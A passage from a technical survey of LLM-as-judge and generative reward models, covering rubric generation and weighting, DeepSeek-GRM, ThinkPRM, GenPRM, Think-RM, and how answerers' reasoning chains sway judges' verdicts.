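The judge's verdict does depend partly on the mixtures. In a test on 398 pairs, Yuan and colleagues rewrote one principle to favor a chosen answer and had the judge produce its mixtures from the altered list. They then inserted those mixtures into a prompt containing the original list. Although the visible principles had not changed, the log-odds of preferring the chosen answer rose by 2.75, which multiplies the odds by about 16.

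The builder gives up a rationale that people can read. A separate model can translate the mixtures back into text, and it recovered the assessments of individual principles almost perfectly in a test on mixtures that the encoder had made from written rationales. The test did not include mixtures that the judge had produced itself. None of the eight sets of tasks is devoted to mathematics or code, so it is unknown whether compression would keep the gains on reasoning problems, where the Qwen3 judges benefited most from a long rationale.

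## Judging by several principles

The 660-token rationales in Yuan and colleagues' study came from a judge that compares two answers on one principle after another, such as accuracy or tone. Zhang and colleagues, who built Mix-GRM, call this breadth reasoning. The judge needs a list of principles (a rubric), gives each answer a sub-verdict on every principle, and combines the sub-verdicts into a verdict. In the simplest version, a sub-verdict $v_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ satisfies principle $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each principle has a weight $w_k$, and the answer with the higher total wins:

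$$s(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, v_k(y).$$

Many judges never calculate this sum. They write about each principle and then state an overall score or a winner, so a reader can't tell how much each principle counted.

### Where the principles come from

A person can write one list of principles and use it for every prompt, as Anthropic's researchers did for Constitutional AI. Prometheus, an open judge from 2023, let users supply their own rubric for each task. Its successor, Prometheus 2, learned from data generated by GPT-4, according to Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who use it as a baseline in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*. A fixed list is easy to inspect and applies the same principles to every answer. But principles for essays are little use for judging code, and paying experts to write a rubric for every prompt is expensive.

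The judge can instead write a new list of principles for each prompt, as DeepSeek-GRM does. This takes little work, and the principles fit the task. However, a judge that has already seen both answers may choose principles that suit the one it is leaning toward.

A separate rubric generator that sees only the prompt can't do that. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write the rubric and one to judge by it. To make the training data, they gave a language model a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers and asked for criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules, which restate explicit demands in the prompt, and the rest are broader principles, such as sound reasoning. The same language model judged the pair with the rubric, and the researchers discarded the rubric if the model picked the rejected answer. They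 used the remaining rubrics to train the generator to write one from the prompt alone. A developer can store that rubric and reuse it for every answer to the prompt.

In one test item, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two rival judges chose the longer answer, which broke the limit, and one of them wrote that both answers met it. Rubric-RM, the judge from this project, had the limit as a hard rule in its rubric and chose the shorter answer.

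Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten test sets, while its starting model, prompted to write a rubric and judge by it, averaged 57.7%. Rubric-RM also learned from labeled preferences, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a good rubric. The same paper includes a more useful comparison, in which an untrained judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, was given rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini. The judge's average rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. Nearly half of that gain came from the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy rose only 1.1 points on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. Rubrics apparently help most when the prompt contains explicit demands that a judge might overlook.

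*Rubricon* (2026) describes other generators, including some that extract principles from written feedback and one that combines lists from several models.

### How DeepSeek-GRM learned to write its own principles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. The judge reads all the answers to a prompt at once. It writes principles with percentage weights, then a critique of the answers, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Its instructions supply four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), and the judge adds principles specific to the task.

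In an early experiment, untrained models gained little from writing their own principles. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on Chat Hard without principles and 75.9% with its own. It scored 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to a correct verdict, but this filter used the labels of the test items. In a later, fairer test, GPT-4o used principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM and scored 78.1%, which is only about nine more correct items than it got without principles.

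The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. In the first, an existing DeepSeek model wrote three rationales, each with principles and scores, for every item in a collection of labeled answers. The researchers discarded rationales in which a wrong answer got the top score, and dropped items as too easy if all three rationales were right. To get examples for harder items, they sampled one more rationale with the right answer revealed in the prompt. The critiques in these rationales sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers then trained Gemma to imitate 186,000 of the remaining rationales, mixed with about a million general instruction examples.

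The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge writes four rationales for each example, and a program gives a rationale +1 if the best answer has strictly the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the verdict, so a set of principles becomes more probable only if it tends to lead to the right scores. Training also needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, because with a weaker one the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks.

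The first stage alone gave an average of 68.8% on four benchmarks, and both stages together gave 69.9%. A version that didn't write principles reached 67.5%.

### Adding up scores from several samples

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times, in shuffled order and with new principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 samples, each answer's total can range from 32 to 320 instead of 1 to 10, so ties become rare.

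Some samples contain bad critiques. To filter them out, the researchers trained a scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict from a rationale whether its scores rank the right answer highest. Only the samples it rates in the top half count toward the sum.

One published case involves two JavaScript functions for a number sequence. Answer 1 adds a stray term to every second number, and Answer 2 is correct. The judge wrote three rationales:

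| Rationale | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Meta model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

The first rationale is wrong that both functions contain a mistake. Answer 2 still has the higher total, and without the first rationale the totals would be 12 to 19.

The next table gives accuracy in percent. "Greedy" means the judge always writes the most probable token. The other DeepSeek-GRM rows use some randomness. The last row is a Bradley-Terry model that the researchers trained from the same Gemma model.

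| Method | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rationale | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| One rationale, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Sum of 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| The best 1 of 32 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

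Liu, Wang and colleagues report that 32 samples add 3.1 points over a single random rationale. The gain is only 1.1 points over a single greedy rationale, which takes the same compute as a random one. The meta model adds another 1.8 points.

They also suggest, on weak evidence, that voting works because every sample brings new principles. Going from one greedy rationale to eight samples added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without them.

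The best way to use the 32 samples depended on the task. Using only the top-rated rationale scored two points higher than summing the best 16 on PPE correctness, but five points lower on RMB. This makes sense if a correctness task needs one rationale that identifies the error, while a preference task benefits from many views of the same answers.

The scalar model beat every version of DeepSeek-GRM on both halves of PPE, including the half with human preferences. DeepSeek-GRM has a higher average because it scored better on RewardBench and RMB, and RMB's labels come from GPT-4.

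### Counting, weighting or judging as a whole

Counting satisfied principles is the simplest way to combine sub-verdicts, but it gives misleading results when several principles reward the same feature. Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Answer A explains in two sentences that the air pressure is lower there. Answer B has four paragraphs with headings and cooking times, but wrongly gives cold air as the cause. The judge compares them on accuracy, completeness, detail and format. A wins on accuracy, but B wins overall because it wins on the other three, mainly by being longer.

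| Way of combining | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the four principles | 1 | 3 | B |
| Give accuracy double weight | 2 | 3 | B |
| Merge completeness, detail and format into "thoroughness" | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Merge them and give accuracy double weight | 2 | 1 | A |

Merging the principles keeps the judge from rewarding B three times for its length. The weight then penalizes a wrong explanation more than a short one.

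In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in which a wrong answer about the capital of France wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They compared weighting methods on six benchmarks, using the same rubrics and sub-verdicts for each method. When GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights at once, accuracy on RubricBench rose only from 77.1% to 77.8%, and accuracy fell on two benchmarks. In their own method, they ask the model which of two principles matters more, for every pair and in both orders. The more important one should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. These ratios form a matrix, and its principal eigenvector gives weights that reconcile them.

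This method reached 79.5% on RubricBench. Its largest gain was on precise instructions, from 72.0% to 76.2%. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and one other setting separately for each benchmark, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use. Weighting a rubric of eight principles takes at least 56 calls to the model, but the same weights then apply to every answer to the prompt.

Importance weights alone don't fix double counting. With $\alpha = 2$ in the boiling-water example, accuracy gets a weight of 0.4 and the other principles get 0.2 each, so B still wins 0.6 to 0.4. A wins only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3.

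Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, deal with the overlap itself. Their upper bound on a judge's error rate falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ measures how well principle $k$ separates better answers from worse ones, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the principles' errors vary together. If $m$ equally good principles have equal weights and their errors correlate at $\rho$, they are equivalent under the formula to only $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent principles. Three principles whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones, but counting gives them three votes.

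Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) first removes redundant principles, then lowers the weights of those that still correlate with each other. On PPE's human preferences, GPT-4o scored 71.2% with equal weights, 72.6% with weights from a language model and 73.7% with the correlation-based weights. The removal step is necessary in a case like the boiling-water example. If the three length-driven principles correlated with each other at 0.8 and accuracy were independent of them, reweighting alone would still give them a combined weight of about 1.9, against 1 for accuracy.

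There is also an argument against merging similar principles. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) collects principles from a model in several roles and removes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently name a similar principle, the agreement may be a sign that it matters, and a model that merges the list may introduce mistakes. This argument is reasonable when the lists are independent, but it doesn't apply to a judge that writes "completeness", "detail" and "format" one after another in a single list.

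#### Leaving the balance to the judge

Rubric-RM reaches its verdict without arithmetic. In the two-paragraph example, it treated the length limit as decisive because that was the easiest demand to verify, and then gave one holistic verdict. Such a judge can let one serious fault outweigh any number of small merits, which isn't possible with a count.

The drawback is that a holistic verdict may contradict the judge's own sub-verdicts. In a failure that Liu, Wang and colleagues published, a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. Response 1 admits that it has no live data, and Response 2 offers new prices. DeepSeek-GRM credited Response 1 on principles with 55% of the weight and Response 2 on principles with 65%, but then scored them 7 and 5 respectively. Adding up the weights would have matched the label, which marks Response 2 as better. The label is questionable,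 however, because Response 2 may well have invented its prices, and the judge could not check them.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) directly compares putting attributes in the judge's prompt as a rubric with fitting weights for them to the reference labels. Both methods used the same six attributes, selected for each judge and data source. Fitted weights did better than the rubric by 1.75 to 2.80 points on three judges. Fitting weights requires labeled pairs, and the study had a median of about 2,100 per source.

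### How good generated rubrics are

Models still write worse rubrics than people do. *RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with rubrics that human annotators wrote from the instructions alone. It reports a 27% accuracy gap between judging with model-written rubrics and judging with human ones.

Missing detail is part of the problem, at least in medicine. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B with human ones, including those of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The model's rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained clinical criteria. Adding random example rubrics to the prompt helped modestly, and adding rubrics for similar questions helped more. These results measure resemblance to human rubrics, not accuracy in judging.

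A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without a rubric and 42.9% with one that a model had written from the prompt alone. On PPE's human preferences, its score fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. The 42.9% is surprisingly low, since guessing would give 50%. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, because generic principles often apply equally to both answers.

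RRD tries to make the principles more specific. It shows the rubric writer eight sample answers and splits any principle that more than two of the answers satisfy. It then drops any principle that ranks answers from a weak model, Llama3-8B, above answers from GPT-4o. Rubrics grew from about 7 principles to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%.

That gain depends heavily on the sample answers. Accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 73.3% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro as well. Since JudgeBench tests correctness, a rubric writer that has read a stronger model's solutions may put the solution into the rubric. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better problem solving rather than broader judging. A principle can also pass the filter by rewarding the strong model's style, a weakness that Liu, Yao and colleagues criticized in older benchmarks.

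Minor principles also add noise. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on 931 criteria for research reports from three systems. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 on the "nice-to-have" criteria and 0.57 and 0.53 on the two more important groups. But on reports from the best system, the judges agreed least on the core criteria.

### Coverage and its price

The main argument for judging by several principles is that a judge with a list is less likely to overlook something. Liang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judge pairs of responses from RewardBench on one to nine criteria and combined the results. Accuracy rose with the number of criteria, and on reasoning tasks it improved by 11.63% over a single criterion. Part of the gain may come from ordinary voting, since nine criteria also produce nine judgments.

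To save computation, Liang and colleagues then trained the judge to put the most decisive criteria first. They ranked criteria by the gap between the two answers' scores, which measures how clearly the answers differ on a criterion but not how much that criterion matters. In the boiling-water example, "detail" could easily rank above "accuracy".

A list of sub-verdicts also lets readers check how the judge reached its overall verdict. Readers who see that B won 3 to 1, with wins on completeness, detail and format, can spot the double counting, which a single score would hide. This helps only if the judge applies the principles it names, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on that.

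*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdicts too, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been imperfect opposites, but the researchers checked them by hand, and such errors are unlikely to explain so large a failure. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found a related bias in Qwen3 judges, which leaned toward the crowd's favorite answer even when given an explicit criterion.

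The sub-verdicts also influence one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's decision on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same prompt, even when the answer stays the same. Judging each criterion in a separate call would prevent this but would take more compute.

Surface features also have an advantage because they are easy to assess. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every matched judge agreed with human labels more closely on verbosity than on any other quality rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A long answer therefore reliably gets credit for its length, but loses points for a factual error only if the judge detects it. DeepSeek-GRM's standing instructions add to the problem by making "level of detail" one of four criteria for every prompt.

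Judging by several principles helps least when the judge can't tell which answer is right. On PPE's code problems, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1%, the level of random guessing, while the scalar model trained on the same base scored 68.8%. With the reference solution in its prompt, DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.6%.

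## Solving or checking the task before judging

DeepSeek-GRM judged code problems much better when it was given the reference solution. A judge without a reference can try to produce one by doing the task itself. The Mix-GRM paper calls this depth reasoning, in which the judge works through the task step by step and bases its verdict on the result.

### One wrong answer, judged in two ways

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give a problem in which Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it. What percentage of her time does she spend editing? A model answered in three steps:

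1. Half of 4 hours is 2 hours, so recording takes 2 hours.
2. The total is 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours.
3. Editing takes (90 / 7.5) × 100 = 12% of the time.

A judge that solves the task first ignores these steps. It calculates 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%, compares this with 12% and rejects the answer. A judge that checks the steps in order accepts the first two, finds that the third divides minutes by hours, and reports step 3 as the first error.

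A judge that solves the problem first can grade an answer that shows no working. But this method doesn't reveal where an answer went wrong, it accepts a correct number that came from faulty steps, and it depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Checking the steps depends less on that ability, because a judge may notice mixed units in a problem it couldn't solve. However, the judge must assess every step correctly. If it does so 98% of the time for each step and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a sound ten-step solution only $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$ of the time.

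Many judges combine the two. The one that caught Carol's 12% redid the faulty step, wrote down the result it expected (20%) and compared.

### Generative Verifiers

That judge was one of several Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned to read a problem and a solution and answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes." One version answers immediately, and the other writes a rationale first. The researchers averaged the second version's scores over 32 rationales per solution. Carol's 12% averaged 0.25, while a scalar verifier scored it 0.84.

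Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training rationales. Keeping only rationales with the right verdict is a weak filter, since a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. The researchers therefore showed Gemini a solution with the correct final answer while it wrote, which made errors easier to find. They left this solution out of the fine-tuning data so that the verifier would learn to work without it.

In the main test, a model wrote many solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. The share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems.

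Much of such a gain comes from having many solutions to choose from, which also helps a scalar verifier. On abstract algebra questions, for example, a single solution was right 37.9% of the time. The scalar verifier raised this to 50%, and the verifier with rationales raised it to 53.5%. On elementary mathematics, the verifier with rationales led the scalar verifier by only half a point. The version without rationales did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the lead comes from the reasoning.

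Teaching the models to solve problems, by adding correct solutions to their training data, improved their verification on every task, although adding too many solutions reduced it again.

### Checking every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first tried reasoning models that had not been trained for this role and found that many never reached a usable verdict. Some started solving the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

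In one case, a 14-billion-parameter model had to check a solution for the value of an infinite continued fraction. It found a faulty step but then tried to calculate the value itself. Its algebra gave the correct value, $\sqrt{2}$, but its numerical calculation gave $1+\sqrt{2}$, the value of the denominator inside the fraction. The model got stuck trying to reconcile the two.

#### ThinkPRM

Khalifa and colleagues reduced these failures with only 1,000 training examples. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote rationales for solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labeled each step as right or wrong. The researchers kept only rationales that agreed with the human label on every step and had at most 4,096 tokens. They fine-tuned four models on these rationales to make ThinkPRM.

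The table shows results on the olympiad problems of ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with labels for the first wrong step. The F1 score is high only if the judge both catches faulty solutions and accepts sound ones. Random guessing scores 39.1.

| Starting model | F1 before → after | Unusable outputs before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
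| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

The smallest model can't have learned much mathematics from 1,000 examples, so it probably learned mainly how to carry out a check and finish with a verdict. The 14B model's gain of 14.5 points also came with an 11-point drop in unusable outputs. But QwQ improved by 22.5 points even though it produced more unusable outputs, so its verdicts must have improved. Without fine-tuning, prompting the 14B model to find the first wrong step raised its score from 72.8 to 77.7, about a third of the gain from fine-tuning.

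Filtering rationales for agreement on every step was important. In a larger experiment, the researchers kept rationales that were right about the outcome, without checking the other steps. This gave them 128,000 examples instead of 65,000 but produced a substantially worse verifier. The looser filter lets in rationales that misjudge several steps but still reach the right verdict.

ThinkPRM, trained on about 8,000 step labels, outperformed a scalar step checker trained on 712,000. When the two picked among candidate answers, ThinkPRM also led by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems, neither of which was in its training data. These tests contained 86 and 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven and nine problems.

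Khalifa and colleagues also describe a weakness they call step label interference. Once ThinkPRM labels a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to label later steps incorrect. This does little harm if the judge only has to find the first error, but it makes the later labels less reliable. ThinkPRM's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them a poor measure of its uncertainty.

#### GenPRM

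Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, made their step labels without human annotators. They had a model complete each unfinished solution 32 to 128 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. A step's label depends on the ratio

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t},$$

and the step counts as correct if $P_t \geq 0.8$. If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong. An older rule accepts a step if any completion succeeds, so it can miss an error that the completing model sometimes repairs. The new rule raised GenPRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

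For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a Python script that tests the step. A program runs the script and returns the output, and GenPRM then answers yes or no. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 23,000 examples, scored 75.2 with one rationale per step and 80.5 with eight votes. A model trained on the same data to answer without a rationale scored 60.0.

Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. With eight votes, a version trained only on analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only on scripts scored 69.6. The full model scored 79.9 when it wrote scripts that were not run, so running them added only 0.6 points.

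QwQ-32B, the model that wrote GenPRM's training rationales, scored 83.7 on the same benchmark with only a prompt, higher than any version of GenPRM, including one with 32 billion parameters and eight votes (82.6). The method therefore mainly gives a small model some of a large model's ability to check.

Running code should matter more when the answer is a program. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge writes and runs its own tests, without access to the official tests or the reference solution. If it rejects a program for failing at run time, it must also submit a generator that produces an input triggering the failure. An external system then runs the program on that input, which tests the judge's reason as well as its verdict.

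### Long rationales on general tasks

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried long reasoning on a mixture of chat, safety, mathematics and code. They had QwQ-32B write ten rationales for each pair in a dataset of human preferences and kept the longest one whose verdict matched the label, which left about 6,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the verdict.

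The resulting judge combines both styles of reasoning. Its instructions name several general criteria, but it often works through the specific task as well. For one geometry problem, it derived the answer 315 and rejected the response that gave 363. For a question about swallowed cleaning chemicals, it considered whether milk and charcoal would be safe treatments for different kinds of chemical.

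The comparison judges used the same starting model and the same pairs, with short rationales written by people or by QwQ. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column shows the average number of tokens on RM-Bench.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 | – |
| Short human rationales, 16 votes | 72.2 | 81.8 | 68.1 | 1,535 |
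| Short QwQ rationales, 16 votes | 72.2 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM, one rationale | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

Think-RM scored 4.5 points higher on RewardBench and 6.5 points higher on RM-Bench than the best judge with short rationales, although the paper's abstract gives the RM-Bench gain as 8%. One long rationale also used less than a third as many tokens as 16 votes from the judge with short QwQ rationales.

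Think-RM gained most on tasks where the judge had something to work out. It scored 12 points higher than the judge that used short human rationales and 16 votes on Chat Hard, 6 points higher on Reasoning and 13 points higher on RM-Bench's mathematics. On RM-Bench's code problems it scored only 54.7%, barely better than guessing, so a long rationale doesn't help if the judge can't follow the program. On HelpSteer3 it gained about one point, and a variant that also graded the strength of each preference gained nothing over short rationales with 16 votes.

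Only Think-RM received reinforcement learning, which could make the comparison unfair, but it already scored 85.4% on RewardBench and 75.2% on RM-Bench before that stage. The long rationales therefore account for nearly all of the gain on those benchmarks. Reinforcement learning mainly shortened the rationales, from 3,229 to 1,799 tokens on RM-Bench, though the small gain on HelpSteer3 depended on it.

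### When solving first helps

A simple model shows how good the judge has to be at the task. Suppose one of two answers is right and the judge solves the problem before choosing. With probability $s$ its solution is correct, and it picks the right answer. If its solution is wrong, it matches the wrong answer with probability $m$, and the judge picks that answer. Otherwise the solution matches neither answer and the judge guesses. Its accuracy is

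$$a = s + \frac{(1-s)(1-m)}{2}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $m = 0.3$, accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 / 2 = 87\%$. With $s = 0.4$ and $m = 0.5$, it is only 55%.

| | $m = 0$ | $m = 0.3$ | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.4$ | 70% | 61% | 55% | 40% |
| $s = 0.6$ | 80% | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| $s = 0.8$ | 90% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

Solving first beats a coin toss only if $s > m/(1+m)$. The more useful comparison is with a judge that reads both answers without solving the problem and is right with probability $b$. Solving first is better if

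$$s > \frac{2b - 1 + m}{1 + m}.$$

For a judge that reaches 70% accuracy by reading the answers, the threshold is a solve rate of 54% when $m = 0.3$ and 60% when $m = 0.5$. Below that threshold, the judge should read the answers or check their steps instead of solving first. RM-R1 uses a simpler rule and solves first on prompts it classifies as reasoning tasks.

The same formula applies to single answers if half of them are right and the judge rejects every answer that differs from its own. With $s = 0.4$ and $m = 0.5$, the judge accepts 40% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is again 55%, and most of its mistakes are rejections of right answers.

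The formula is optimistic in two ways. It treats $s$ as the same for every pair, but wrong answers are more common on hard problems, where the judge is also more likely to fail. It also assumes that seeing the answers doesn't influence the judge's solution. GPT-4 made its mistake on the book purchase only when it could see the wrong total. A builder can avoid this influence by having the judge solve the problem before it sees any answers.

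### Mistakes that judge and answerer share

A judge's wrong solution does the most damage when it matches the wrong answer, because the judge then takes the match as confirmation. If the two differ, it can still guess correctly. When the judge has a 40% chance of solving the task ($s = 0.4$), raising the chance that a wrong solution matches the wrong answer ($m$) from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy from 70% to 40%.

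*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures almost exactly this quantity, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing the judge with a better one may raise both $s$ and $m$.

*Pramana* (2026) cites a rate of about 60% across more than 350 models. If that figure comes from multiple-choice questions, it probably overstates $m$ for open problems. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models that err at random will choose the same one a third of the time. Chance agreement is less likely on a calculation, which can go wrong in many more ways.

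Judges also share errors with one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. Some of it may come from wrong reference labels, since two judges that both answer correctly will both be marked wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors between two different kinds of judge, but could not separate the effect of disagreement among human raters from other causes such as shared training.

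However, other evidence suggests that a second judge from another developer would catch many errors that the first one misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are still compatible with some correlation between the judges' errors. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, two judges that each fail independently on 20% of items would overlap by about 11%.

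### Reading the answerer's reasoning

Many models now produce a reasoning chain before their answer, and a builder could show this chain to the judge as extra evidence. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested the effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Their judges saw a question and its answer, with or without the chain that had led to the answer. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own and had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

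On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-32B answered 35.6% correctly. Qwen3-8B, acting as judge, accepted 63.8% of Qwen3-32B's answers without the reasoning chains and 93.6% with them, including about nine in ten of the wrong answers. Adding the chains lowered the judge's agreement with the labels from 54.6% to 41.2%, compared with the 64.4% it would have reached by rejecting every answer.

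The reasoning chains can be persuasive because they remain consistent after an early mistake. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a plausible account of the wrong woman.

Stronger judges sometimes benefited from the chains. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the chains raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement from 75.8% to 84.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 63.4% to 76.2%. However, only 23.2% of these answers were correct, so rejecting them all would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1 scored with the chains. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its chains lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%.

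With the chains, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9% on a set of MATH answers with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. On GSM8K, its agreement on its own answers rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94% of the answers were correct and it passed 99% of them, so the rise may not show that the chains help weak judges.

Tu and colleagues also tested what the judges were reacting to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each chain. The answers stayed the same, but Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. When the statements were at the end of the chain, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell only to 86.0%. The judges were evidently responding to how smoothly the chain read, particularly at the beginning.

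These results don't count against depth reasoning, because no judge in the study used it. A judge that solves the problem itself makes a second attempt, which can disagree with the answerer's, whereas one that follows the answerer's chain may repeat its mistakes, which pushes $m$ toward 1 in the formula. Step-by-step checkers run a similar risk because they have to read the answerer's steps. Redoing each calculation, as the verifier did with Carol's percentage, reduces this risk somewhat.

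Doing its own reasoning would not necessarily have helped Qwen3-8B judge the factual questions. When it answered them itself, with a reasoning chain, it got 23.2% right. With $s = 0.232$, solving first does worse than guessing once $m$ exceeds 0.30. More reasoning can't supply a name or date that the model never learned, so for such questions the judge needs a source where it can look up the answer.

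## Matching the style of reasoning to the task

A judge can miss a wrong answer when it goes through a list of principles, and it can miss nearly everything else when it concentrates on working out the answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both failures. In their example of the second, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is really a puppet of Pakistan. One answer is detailed but in English, and the other, which is labeled as better, is in Japanese. In the breadth rationale, the judge includes a principle about the user's language and correctly picks the Japanese answer. In the depth rationale, the judge goes into the history, finds the English answer more thorough and picks it.

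The other case is a multiple-choice question about which chemical reaction is most likely to occur. One answer correctly chooses zinc with silver nitrate. The other covers more of the options but chooses magnesium with potassium nitrate, which is wrong because magnesium can't displace potassium, a more reactive metal. In the breadth rationale, the judge rewards the wrong answer for its completeness and detail. In the depth rationale, the judge solves the problem first and picks the right answer.

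Mix-GRM is an attempt to get both cases right with a single judge, which uses breadth on preference tasks and depth on correctness tasks.

### How Mix-GRM learned two styles

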